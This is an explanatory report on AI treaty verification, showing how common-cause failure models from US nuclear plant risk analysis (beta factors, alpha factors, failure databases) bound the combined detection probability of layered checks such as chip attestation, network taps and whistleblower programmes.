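# Common-cause failure models and the combined detection probability of AI treaty verification

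## Verification layers and the independence assumption

AI treaty verification checks whether a state that has agreed to limit its AI development is keeping to those limits. No such treaty is in force. Proposals for one nearly always combine several kinds of checks, so that one can catch a violation that another misses. How much this improves detection depends on whether the checks fail separately or together. Nuclear engineers have faced the same question about backup pumps and generators for decades. When two or more components fail from a shared cause, they call it a common-cause failure.

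### What a verifier has to establish

An agreement on AI could restrict different things. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several hypothetical rules, including regular tests of the most advanced models for risks to international security, a halt to work on any model whose risks nobody can manage, public disclosure of the computing used in training, and limits on models specialised for military use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines a blunter rule, a cap on the total computing used in any one training run, because the size of a run is a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model.

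Rules like these can be checked because AI work needs chips. Algorithms and data take up hardly any physical space, and electricity has many other uses, but large-scale AI work (as Baker and colleagues define it) takes thousands of high-end chips over several months, and those chips have to be housed somewhere.

Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security, "Prover" for the party trying to show that it complies and "Verifier" for the party checking. The Prover declares which large clusters of chips it owns and what it ran on them. The Verifier has to establish that the declared computing complies with the rules and that no undeclared computing exists. A declaration can be false, or it can be honest and still describe a violation, as when a state declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices that it lacked a required approval. Undeclared work can run inside a declared data centre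 or in a hidden one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an unusual kind of hidden site, a data centre on the seabed.

A violator needs only one of these four routes. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational Prover will take the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole regime's chance of detecting a violation is about the same as its chance on that route. They leave aside a Prover who spreads small violations over several routes.

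Baker and colleagues define a *mechanism* as any method that helps close at least one route. A *verification layer* is a set of similar mechanisms that covers all four routes, and so could check compliance on its own. They propose six layers, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes and national intelligence.

### Where verification stood in late 2026

Demand for verification had run well ahead of supply. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) gave the usual explanation that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want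 neutral rules and some way to confirm that everyone is slowing at the same time. In September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments in a way that accounts for the difficulty of verification.

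Governments had moved less. At the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US and China agreed to hold official talks on AI safety, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* listed verification among the concerns that could trouble those talks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. In September the White House signed an accord with six AI firms, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as a voluntary arrangement about internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these steps obliges one state to let another check its data centres.

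Existing verification hardware is at pilot scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the engineering firm Amodo, describes putting network taps (devices that copy the data passing along a cable) on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, as part of a system that re-runs declared work to check that the results match. The post also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team attacks verification mechanisms on racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures. A rack holds dozens of chips, while the rules in question concern clusters of thousands. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a tap for the traffic of an entire data centre and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for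 a few months.

Software is somewhat further along. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on one another's private data without revealing the data. The demonstration used confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data secret while a program works on it. Harack adds that industry built the feature for commercial purposes, and that relying on it against a determined United States or China might be foolhardy.

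The general verdict is roughly the same. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but would need some years of serious effort to verify rules on data-centre computing. Baker and colleagues expected the chip-based and device-based layers to stay open to circumvention until research advances. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (late November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, still describe mechanisms that vary in maturity and need more testing. The blogger David (in Somerville) surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 1, 2026) and concluded that a training pause agreed then would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

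Not everyone thinks verification hardware is the bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies with read-only access to messages, code and computing logs, while audits of chip makers guard against hidden projects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as currently deployable, though labour-intensive and unable to give continuous coverage. Inspection would obviously be difficult politically. The article replies that states can steal most of the secrets inspectors would see anyway, but even if that is true, it may not persuade a government to hand them over. The inspectors would also rely heavily on monitoring systems that the inspected company already runs, so one set of doctored logs could mislead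 every inspector who reads them.

Hardware and inspection specialists mostly agree that verification should not rely on a single method. Amodo wants its devices layered with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, and Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend combining methods because every tool is imperfect.

### Multiplying the misses

The appeal of combining layers is easiest to see with numbers. Take three layers:

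- chip attestation, in which hardware sends a cryptographically signed statement of what it is or what software it runs
- network taps
- personnel reporting, which includes whistleblowing

Suppose each layer has a *miss probability*, q, of 10%, meaning that it fails to detect one in ten violations. This figure is illustrative. It was chosen to make the arithmetic easy and isn't based on tests of any real mechanism.

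A *joint miss* is a violation that all three layers fail to detect. If the layers are independent, the miss probabilities multiply:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The *combined detection probability*, the chance that at least one layer detects the violation, is one minus the joint miss probability. For these three layers it is 99.9%, although each is rather mediocre on its own.

*Independence* means that one layer's miss does not change the probability that another misses. Without it, the joint miss probability is the probability that the first layer misses, times the probability that the second misses *given that the first has missed*, times the probability that the third misses given that both others have. Suppose each layer misses 10% of violations overall, but the second misses 30% of those the first missed, and the third misses 50% of those both others missed. The joint miss probability is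 then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, which is fifteen times the 0.001 expected under independence, and combined detection falls from 99.9% to 98.5%. Testing the layers separately would not reveal this, since each could still miss exactly 10% of violations. At the extreme, where all three always miss the same violations, combined detection is 90% and two of the layers add nothing.

Independence is sometimes a sound assumption. Cankaya and colleagues use it for spot checks on the records from their tap. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 checks catch at least one 96% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities is justified here because the Verifier chooses the sample at random, after the Prover has committed to the records. But every check depends on the records being complete.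 If the Prover sends its results out through an untapped cable, those results never enter the records, and all 3,200 checks miss them. The design therefore assumes physical monitoring of the site to make sure that all traffic passes through the tap.

No random draw justifies treating whole layers as independent, and it is not hard to find causes of failure that several of them might share. Scher and Thiergart compare two ways of tracking chips, one with human inspectors who count them and one with chips that report their own location, and note that both depend on securing the supply chain. A batch of chips diverted at the factory, before the first count and without the reporting feature, would escape both. Weak tests of the models could be another shared cause. Chip attestation and network taps can each help establish which model a state trained, but somebody then has to test that model for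 danger, and MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report notes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. If both layers rely on the same inadequate test, both will clear the same dangerous model.

Equipment failures aren't deliberately timed for when a backup is out of service, but a state that intends to cheat would look for such an opportunity. It would prefer a plan that defeats all three layers to one that defeats a single layer thoroughly. The 10% figures should therefore describe the kind of violation a capable state would actually attempt. Averaging over easier violations could make the layers look both more effective and more independent than they are.

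### When any alarm counts as detection

The 99.9% figure also assumes that an alarm from any one layer counts as detection. This rule is natural for a Verifier whose main fear is missing a violation, but it also counts every layer's false alarms. Suppose each layer wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of the years in which the Prover complies (again an illustrative figure). With three independent layers, the chance of at least one false alarm in a compliant year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, so a fully compliant state would come under suspicion roughly one year in seven. If violations happened in one year out of fifty, about seven of every eight years with an alarm would be years without a violation.

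A single alarm under this rule can hardly justify sanctions, but it can justify asking for clarification. Baker and colleagues include the rate of false alarms among their criteria for judging mechanisms. They suggest that a Verifier with ambiguous evidence start by asking for clarification, then move up through focused investigation and more intrusive checks to temporary shutdowns of clusters or partial penalties. In the running example, "detection" means reaching the first of these steps.

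Dependence affects misses and false alarms differently, and two layers are enough to show how. Record each layer's result on a violation as 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and let ρ be the correlation between the two records. When both layers have miss probability q, the joint miss probability is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.1, that is 0.01 if ρ is zero and 0.028 if ρ is 0.2. Replacing q with the 5% false-alarm rate in the same formula gives the chance that both layers raise a false alarm in the same year. The table compares the any-alarm rule with a stricter rule that requires both layers to raise an alarm.

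| Correlation ρ | Any alarm: violations missed | Any alarm: compliant years with an alarm | Both must agree: violations missed | Both must agree: compliant years with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.75% | 19.0% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 8.8% | 17.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Positive correlation makes the two layers' errors coincide more often without changing either layer's error rate. Under the any-alarm rule, a violation escapes only when both layers miss it, so correlated misses let more violations escape. Correlation between false alarms is mildly beneficial, because more of them fall in the same year and fewer compliant years contain an alarm.

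If both layers must flag a violation before it counts, correlated false alarms matter more than correlated misses. A miss by either layer is enough to let a violation through, so it helps a little if the misses coincide. A false accusation requires both layers to err together, and a correlation of only 0.2 makes that almost five times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. For example, a botched software update that broke the chips' attestations and garbled the tap records in the same week would look like confirmation from two sources. A state that fears wrongful accusation more than a missed violation might well insist on requiring agreement, and it would then have to worry about shared causes of false alarms.

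The table uses one value of ρ for both misses and false alarms only to keep the comparison simple. Misses happen when somebody is hiding something, so their causes can be entirely different from those of false alarms. For example, a stolen signing key could help a violator pass attestation without ever producing a false alarm. A low correlation between false alarms in peacetime trials would therefore be little evidence about whether the layers would miss the same violation.

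## Six proposed layers for AI agreements and the limit set by a common cause

Shared causes of failure matter most to proposals that stack many layers of verification. Baker and colleagues propose six layers and call them "largely independent", but they mean this in a weaker sense than the statistical independence that justifies multiplying the layers' miss probabilities.

### What the six layers would do

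The first layer is inside the AI chips. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, would keep monitoring software running on every chip. The chips would then sign certificates stating which code and data produced each model or output. Some chips might also be "compliance-locked", or unable to run prohibited work, which would make a hidden data centre much less useful to a violator. This layer gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but it is also the hardest to secure, because companies loyal to the Prover may have designed and built the chips. Baker and colleagues think fixing this could mean replacing millions of chips.

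Two layers monitor the chips from outside. Network taps log samples of the data moving between chips or servers, and the Verifier checks whether the declared work accounts for that traffic. In 2025 Baker and colleagues called this analysis an unsolved problem. Taps on individual chips would capture the most traffic, but they would require redesigning proprietary connections that carry on the order of a terabyte per second. Taps between servers are easier to build but capture less.

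Analog sensors, the other outside layer, measure physical quantities such as power draw. The Verifier uses the readings to estimate how much computing took place, re-runs random parts of the declared work to check the declarations, and looks for computing that the declared work can't explain. The estimate is rough because a chip may deliver from under 1% to around 90% of its peak computing rate, depending on the work. A small violation could therefore go undetected within the margin of error.

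The last three layers rely on people. In a whistleblower programme, staff would regularly visit a building that the Verifier secures, so that their employer could not tell a report from a routine visit. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies in the accounts of staff who do not mean to reveal anything. National intelligence agencies would gather evidence with or without the Prover's cooperation. All three depend on AI projects being too large to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out data-centre builders and suppliers' staff. They add that automating AI research could shrink these teams.

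Baker and colleagues formed the layers by grouping the mechanisms that looked plausibly robust according to their assumptions and trade-offs, with as little overlap between groups as possible. "Independent" therefore means that the layers use different mechanisms, which can still miss the same violation for the same reason.

Even the mechanisms overlap a little. Compliance locks don't restrict chips made without them, so somebody first has to find the chip factories and the older clusters, probably through human sources and satellite images. For the hidden-data-centre route, the chip layer therefore depends on the personnel layers.

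Baker and colleagues' doubts about today's chip and device layers also reduce the count. Until research resolves those doubts, a six-layer regime would in practice rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and a single loyal, well-guarded team could hamper all three.

### What the layers have in common

The table brings together the shared dependencies, most of which Baker and colleagues discuss in separate parts of their report.

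| Shared dependency | Layers that rely on it | How one failure could defeat several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Chips, taps, sensors | A supplier working for the Prover hides flaws in both the AI chips and the monitoring devices |
| Trusted clusters (computers that both sides secure and use to analyse monitoring data) | Taps, sensors, some chip-based checks | Corrupted analysis software accepts false records from every source |
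| Cryptography | Chips, taps, sensors | Stolen keys let the Prover forge certificates and device records |
| Access granted by the host state | All except, in part, national intelligence | The state steers inspectors, devices and interviewers away from the violation |
| Loyalty of the workforce | Whistleblowers, interviews, human intelligence | A small, vetted team keeps silent |

The supplier problem is the easiest to reduce, because the Verifier can buy taps and sensors from companies it trusts even if it has no say over the AI chips. Sharing can also come from an attempt to save effort. Baker and colleagues note that many of the technical mechanisms face the same security challenges and may be able to use the same solutions. A small, heavily audited operating system used in all three technical layers would probably be safer than three hasty ones. It would also give an attacker one program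 whose flaws open all three layers. (Flaws that several chip vendors share raise a similar problem.)

Confidential computing would strengthen the chip layer but may encrypt the traffic that the taps need to read. The Prover would then have to share keys with the analysis equipment or turn confidential computing off in normal operation.

More of the layers depend on host access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its approval, and those that need rules about hardware. Of the six layers, only national intelligence clearly belongs in the first group. If a state openly refused access, the Verifier could treat the refusal itself as a sign of a violation, as Baker and colleagues point out, so the failure would not be silent. Partial access is harder to deal with, because a state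 might admit every device and inspector to the declared halls and still control what all of them observe.

No single entry in the table defeats all six layers, but one plan could combine several entries. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, warns in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) that the most severe hazards, such as earthquakes, can threaten more than one level of defence at once. The closest equivalent for a treaty would be a concealment programme run by a national security service. Such a service could corrupt a supplier, pick the staff and counter foreign spies at the same time.

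Baker and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, that the layers protect one another. To defeat the chip layer, people have to find a flaw, tamper with hardware or slip an altered design into a factory, and any of them could become an informant. One interviewee who had worked in hardware manufacturing said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. As an illustration, suppose the chip layer and whistleblowers each miss 10% of violations overall, but whistleblowers miss only 5% of those that get past the chip layer. Together they miss 0.5%, half the 1% that independence would predict.

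This is a good argument when evading one layer requires extra accomplices. It is weaker if the flaw is already in the chips and two trusted engineers can exploit it. Since the Prover chooses the method of evasion, a Verifier can't count on it requiring extra accomplices.

### The beta factor and its ceiling

The *beta factor*, β, is the simplest way to include a shared cause in the calculation. It is the fraction of a layer's miss probability that comes from a cause defeating all layers together. Engineers estimate it from failure records, or from checklists where records are lacking. No such records exist for AI verification, so every value below is illustrative.

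Let each of n layers have miss probability q. The model splits q into two parts:

- βq, the probability that the shared cause is present and every layer misses
- (1 − β)q, the probability that a layer misses for a reason of its own

A violation can escape all the layers in two ways. The shared cause may be present, with probability βq. Otherwise every layer has to miss for its own reason, and because those reasons are independent, their probabilities multiply. Adding the two gives

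joint miss ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The formula is approximate because the second term should count only cases where the shared cause is absent. To correct this while keeping each layer's total miss probability at exactly q, we divide the second term by (1 − βq)ⁿ⁻¹. The correction hardly matters when q is small.

Take the three layers from the earlier example, each missing 10% of violations. Under independence the joint miss probability was 0.001. If β is 0.01, so that one miss in a hundred comes from the shared cause, it becomes

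0.001 + 0.099³ ≈ 0.002

A dependence that small already doubles the number of violations that escape. If β is 0.1, the probability that a violation escapes is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107. Combined detection falls from 99.9% to 98.9%, and more than nine in ten of the escapes come from the shared cause.

Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so combined detection can never exceed 1 − βq as long as the new layers are open to the same cause. With q and β both at 0.1, the ceiling is 99%. Three layers already reach 98.9%, so all further layers together would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

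The effect is larger in a full stack of weaker layers. The next table compares independent layers with layers that have a β of 0.05, assuming each layer misses 30% of violations.

| Number of layers | Violations missed if independent | Violations missed if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 1.55% |

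The independence assumption becomes less safe as a proposal adds layers. It causes little error with two layers, but with six it understates the joint miss probability by a factor of about 21 (0.0007 instead of 0.0155).

The model also helps in deciding where to spend money. Four layers with β cut to 0.025 would miss about 1.48% of violations, slightly fewer than the 1.55% missed by six layers with β at 0.05. Buying the taps and the chips from unrelated suppliers might therefore do as much good as building two more layers. Adding a seventh layer of the same kind would reduce the 1.55% only to 1.52%. A seventh layer that missed just as often but shared no causes of failure with the other six would catch 70% of what they missed, leaving about 0.47%.

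Repeating the checks doesn't necessarily raise the limit either. If the shared cause is a stolen key that nobody has noticed, next year's checks will miss the violation for the same reason as this year's.

The beta factor is a crude model for more than two layers. Guidance from IGEM, the British professional body for gas engineers, states that the basic version applies to a redundant pair and that β needs modifying when there are more items. The model cannot represent a cause that defeats only two of six layers, such as corrupted analysis software that spoils the tap and sensor data but does not affect whistleblowers. Treating every such cause as if it defeated all six would overstate the joint miss probability, and omitting them all would understate it.

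### From β to correlation

A tester who runs the same trial violations past two layers can measure the correlation, ρ, between their misses. If each layer misses with probability q, both miss with probability q² + ρq(1 − q), as before. The first term is the probability that both would miss if the layers were independent. The second is the excess over q², because ρ is defined as that excess divided by q(1 − q), the variance of a single layer's results when a miss is scored as 1 and a detection as 0.

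Setting this equal to the exact beta-factor result for two layers gives

ρ = β(1 − q) / (1 − βq)

When q is small, ρ and β are nearly equal. With both q and β at 0.1, ρ is 0.09. In that case, described above, three layers missed more than ten times as many violations as independence predicts, even though many researchers would call a correlation of 0.09 negligible.

If two layers miss violations equally often, ρ is the second layer's miss rate on violations the first missed, minus its miss rate on violations the first caught.

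*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content (2026)* made such a measurement for two detectors of AI-written text, testing whether their errors were independent. Their false alarms on human-written text were independent, but their misses on AI-written text had a correlation of 0.27 in one test collection and 0.18 in another. Checking only the false alarms would have wrongly suggested that the misses were independent too.

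The same work found a stronger overlap between two detectors from a single developer. One missed 36% of the texts the other missed, but only 4% of the texts the other caught. The researchers suggest that the two might share a detection strategy or training data, and warn that treating them as independent would count the same evidence twice.

Detecting text is very different from verifying a treaty, and most of the text in such tests was probably not written by a state trying to hide something. But these detectors are separate products, and their misses still overlapped. If two verification layers each missed 10% of violations, and their misses had a correlation in the same range, between 2.6% and 3.4% of violations would get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

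Correlations between pairs of layers do not determine how often three layers all miss a violation. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of violations and every pair has a correlation of 0.2. Then 2.8% of violations get past both layers in any given pair. The probability that all three miss a violation could be anywhere from zero, if the third layer always catches what the other two miss, to 2.8%, if every pair misses the same violations. The beta factor gives 2.2%, because it assumes that whatever defeats two layers together usually defeats the third.

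The damage from a modest correlation grows quickly with the number of layers or advisers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers (2026)* simulated panels of AI advisers and recorded how often every adviser on a panel was wrong. For one panel size, the chance was about 5 in 100 million when the advisers were independent and about 5 in 10,000 with a correlation of 0.2. That 0.2 is not directly comparable to ρ here, because it is the correlation between hidden scores that determine whether each adviser answers correctly. The correlation between the errors themselves would be lower.

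### What holds without any dependence data

Even if nobody knows β or ρ, the combined detection probability has a lower bound. A joint miss requires every layer to miss, so it can't be more likely than a miss by the best layer alone. If three layers each have a 10% chance of missing, combined detection is therefore at least 90%. This bound holds under any form of dependence, including when a Prover plans around all the layers at once.

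The joint miss probability also has a lower bound, which is the sum of the n layers' miss probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that result is negative. For any reasonably good set of layers the bound is zero, so three layers that each miss 10% of violations could in principle catch everything between them, if their blind spots never all overlapped.

A little testing can narrow the range of 90% to 100%, because the full set of layers cannot miss more violations than any two of them both miss. If trials showed that 2% of violations were missed by both the chip layer and the whistleblower programme, a six-layer regime containing both would miss at most 2%, whatever weaknesses the other four share. A Verifier with a limited budget might therefore test the two layers that seem least alike.

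Researchers on AI agents have also found that assuming independence is not a safe default, because it can err in either direction. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents (2026)* calculates the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with what is known about the correlations, and compares it with a simulation that assumes independence. With nothing known about the correlations, the simulation consistently underestimated the worst case. When the researchers specified that the inputs were positively correlated, the simulation overestimated the risk and raised too many false alarms.

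For a treaty, the guaranteed figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the best layer's detection probability. If a capable state would evade that layer half the time, the guaranteed figure drops to 50%.

### How much detection is enough

A sceptic could accept all of this and still find it unimportant, because with β at 0.1 the three-layer regime detects 98.9% of violations, and few governments would risk a violation for a 1.1% chance of escaping detection.

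The objection is largely right for those numbers. Suppose a state weighs its gain from an undetected violation against its loss from a detected one, and cares only about the average outcome. At 99.9% detection, a violation is worthwhile only if the gain is at least 999 times the loss. At 98.9%, the gain must still be about 92 times the loss, and most violations would fall short of either threshold.

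The three-layer example is generous, though, because Baker and colleagues describe the personnel layers' effectiveness as unclear and also have doubts about the technical ones. If six layers each miss half of all violations, the joint miss probability is 1.6% under independence, but 10.4% under the beta-factor model with β at 0.2 (10.7% with the exact formula). The gain that makes cheating worthwhile therefore falls from 63 times the loss to between eight and nine times.

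Whether that is too low depends on what the state expects to gain. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI would give a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this might accept a one-in-ten chance of success. The loss if caught is just as uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement methods, leaves open what response to detection would deter a violation. If the penalty is a diplomatic protest, even 98.9% detection may not deter much. At that level, negotiators would probably gain more from agreeing on a credible penalty than from raising the detection probability further.

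Verification also has uses besides deterrence. Baker and colleagues mention that a Verifier might be satisfied with 90% confidence that the Prover complies. Leaving false alarms aside, if no layer of the weak six-layer regime raised an alarm, a Verifier who began with 50% confidence in compliance would end with about 90%, just enough to meet that standard. So a regime with a serious common-cause problem can still be informative enough to be worth having.

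Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warn AI verification researchers against judging proposals by the worst case. They write from experience with nuclear weapons policy, where fear of a Soviet first strike persisted in American planning. Their warning also applies to β. Anyone can imagine a cause that defeats all six layers, and a government that demanded proof that no such cause exists would never sign an agreement. The lower bound that holds under any dependence between layers is useful, but requiring an agreement to be adequate on that bound alone would mean counting only the best layer.

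The choice of β could easily become political. In the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number was a judgement about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. Opponents of a ban could assume the conditions most favourable to a hidden test, and supporters could stress how hard it would be to hide one. With no failure data for AI layers, an opponent of a treaty can pick a β of 0.3 and a supporter 0.01, and nobody can yet show that either is wrong. Publishing the combined detection probability for a range of β values, along with the shared causes behind each, would at least show what the two sides disagree about.

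Daley adds that detection has to come early enough for other states to respond. An alarm is of little use after the prohibited model has been trained and copied. A late detection should therefore count as a miss in q, which makes delay another possible shared cause of misses. For example, if the host state takes three months to approve any request for access, inspections and interviews will both be late for the same violation.

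Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Closer monitoring gives more assurance, but it also exposes more secrets, and the inspected state responds by limiting what the monitors may collect. That leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the treaty use to demand still closer monitoring.

Reducing β could set off the same cycle. A second trusted cluster with its own software would remove one shared cause, but it would also be a second place where model weights or training methods could leak. If the Prover responded by restricting what every device may record, that restriction would be a new common cause written into the treaty.

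## Failure records of US nuclear plants and the models fitted to them

Records of past failures would settle much of the argument over β. AI verification has no such records, but US nuclear plants have reported equipment failures for decades, and analysts have sorted the reports by how many machines failed together. Reactor risk studies use the resulting ratios to estimate the probability of shared failures.

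### From one fraction to a national database

A reactor has several copies of vital equipment, such as cooling pumps and emergency generators. Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor developer General Atomic, proposed the beta factor model in 1975. It assumes that a shared failure disables every copy, which is reasonable for two generators but rather unrealistic for six valves.

Later models added parameters, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) standardised their use. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, trace the official guidance to a January 1988 report that set out four steps: modelling the system's logic, identifying groups of components that might fail together, fitting a common-cause model to data, and calculating the system's failure probability.

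Three more reports followed in 1998. The first described a new database of common-cause events from 1980 to 1995. In the second, the NRC published estimates from that database for risk studies of commercial plants. Analysts still use the third, *Guidelines on Modeling Common-Cause Failures in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-5485).

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the database for the NRC. Two analysts review every event, a risk analyst then checks the results, and outside experts, usually from industry, check them again. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that identifying and coding the events still depends partly on engineering judgement.

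### Different drivers, identical pumps

One example in the 1998 guide is an auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when a reactor's main supply stops. It has three pump trains, each with a pump, the motor or turbine that drives it, and valves and pipes. The drivers differ, but the pumps are mechanically identical.

When trains have identical pumps but different drivers, the guide recommends modeling the pumps and drivers separately. The drivers can be treated as independent, while the pumps form a common-cause group. Multiplying the failure probabilities of whole trains because their drivers differ would leave out common-cause failures of the pumps.

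Suppose a reactor has three cooling trains, each with a pump and a driver, and any one train can cool the reactor. Each driver fails on 1% of demands and each pump on 0.1%, and 7% of pump failures hit all three pumps (close to what the guide's generic values imply). If every failure were independent, the chance of losing all three trains would be about 0.011³, or 1.3 in a million. The shared pump failures add 0.07 × 0.001, or 70 in a million. Common causes therefore account for about 98% of the system's unavailability, even though pumps cause only one in eleven individual train failures.

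Verification layers could easily have the same structure, for example if chip attestation and network taps check signatures with the same piece of code.

### Alpha factors and Greek letters

For a group of three components, the two standard models divide failures into three kinds:

- Q1 is the probability of a failure that hits one particular component and no other
- Q2 is the probability of a failure that hits one particular pair and spares the third component
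- Q3 is the probability of a failure that hits all three

Each component belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so its total failure probability is

q = Q1 + 2Q2 + Q3

The alpha factor model starts from counts of failure events. The *alpha factors* α1, α2 and α3 are the fractions of those events that involve exactly one, two or three components. If a plant recorded 95 single failures, three double failures and two triple failures, its alpha factors would be 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh describe the model as using an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures.

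A triple failure counts as one event but disables three components, so the alpha factors need reweighting before they describe what happens to a single component. The weighted total is

αt = α1 + 2α2 + 3α3

and the three probabilities are

Q1 = (α1/αt)q

Q2 = (α2/αt)q

Q3 = (3α3/αt)q

These formulas suit data from tests that run all three components together.

The *multiple Greek letter model* starts from a single failed component and works outward. Here β has a wider meaning than in the beta-factor model. It is the fraction of a component's failure probability that at least one other component shares. A second parameter, γ, is the fraction of those shared failures that reach the third component as well. Then

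Q1 = (1 − β)q

Q2 = ½β(1 − γ)q

Q3 = βγq

If γ is 1, every shared failure hits all three components, and the model reduces to Fleming's.

Setting the two versions of Q1, Q2 and Q3 equal gives the conversion:

β = (2α2 + 3α3)/αt

γ = 3α3/(2α2 + 3α3)

For a group of three components, the 1998 guide gives analysts with no operating data the generic values α2 = 0.0242 and α3 = 0.0258, which leaves 0.95 for α1. These convert to a β of 0.117 and a γ of 0.615. So nearly 12% of a component's failures are shared with at least one other component, and a little over 60% of those shared failures disable all three.

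The two models give the same answer once converted. Analysts can calculate alpha factors directly from event data, and *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason the model is so widely used.

### How event reports become alpha factors

Some reported events are hard to count as single, double or triple failures. One pump may have seized while its neighbour only ran hot, or two pumps may have failed a week apart for reasons that look similar. Analysts therefore record each event as an *impact vector*, a list of numbers showing how many single failures, double failures and so on the event represents.

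If two of four components clearly failed together from one cause, the vector is (0, 1, 0, 0). In doubtful cases, the analysts give each component a degradation value, from 1 for outright failure down to 0.1 for a slight problem. They also weight the event by how close together in time the failures came and how likely they were to share a cause.

One event in the database, in a group of two, has the vector (1.8, 0.1). That would result if both components failed outright but the analysts put only 10% weight on this having been one shared event. They would count a tenth of a double failure and nine-tenths of two separate single failures:

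0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0.1)

Plants also have groups of different sizes, so analysts convert each event into what it would have looked like in a group of the size they are studying, which lets them use every event. Converting from a larger group to a smaller one uses ordinary probability. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists a 2014 event in which two of three diesel generators failed because of a manufacturing error. One-third of the pairs that can be drawn from the three generators contain both failed ones, and two-thirds contain one, so the event becomes (0.667, 0.333) for a group of two.

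Converting failure records from a smaller group of components to a larger one requires guessing, for example, whether a third pump would have failed when both pumps in a pair did. The database method uses a conditional probability for this guess. The 2003 update cut the recommended maximum for that probability from 0.85 to 0.50 after finding the older figure very conservative.

The choice matters a great deal for groups of three. The database contains 268 common-cause events from 1997 to 2015. Every component failed outright in 56 of them, 34 of which were in groups of two. At 0.50, those 34 events alone would add 17 hypothetical complete failures to the data for groups of three, where plants had recorded 12. Apparently to avoid this, a 2010 white paper fitted a curve to the fraction of complete failures at each group size. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce that curve with the standard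 functions they tried, so they fitted a different one.

Their calculation for groups of three then goes as follows:

1. The partial events, converted to groups of three, contribute about 9.3 triple failures.
2. The curve estimates 11.8 complete failures, for a total of about 21.0.
3. Scaling the database's 7,493 independent failures to the size of the group gives about 4,297.
4. Adding all the single and double failures from the common-cause events brings the total to about 4,492 failure events.
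5. The estimate of α3 is 21.0 divided by 4,492, or 0.0047.

With the upward conversion at 0.50 instead of the curve, α3 would have been about 0.011, more than twice the value the curve gave for the same plants and events.

### Why the testing schedule changes the formula

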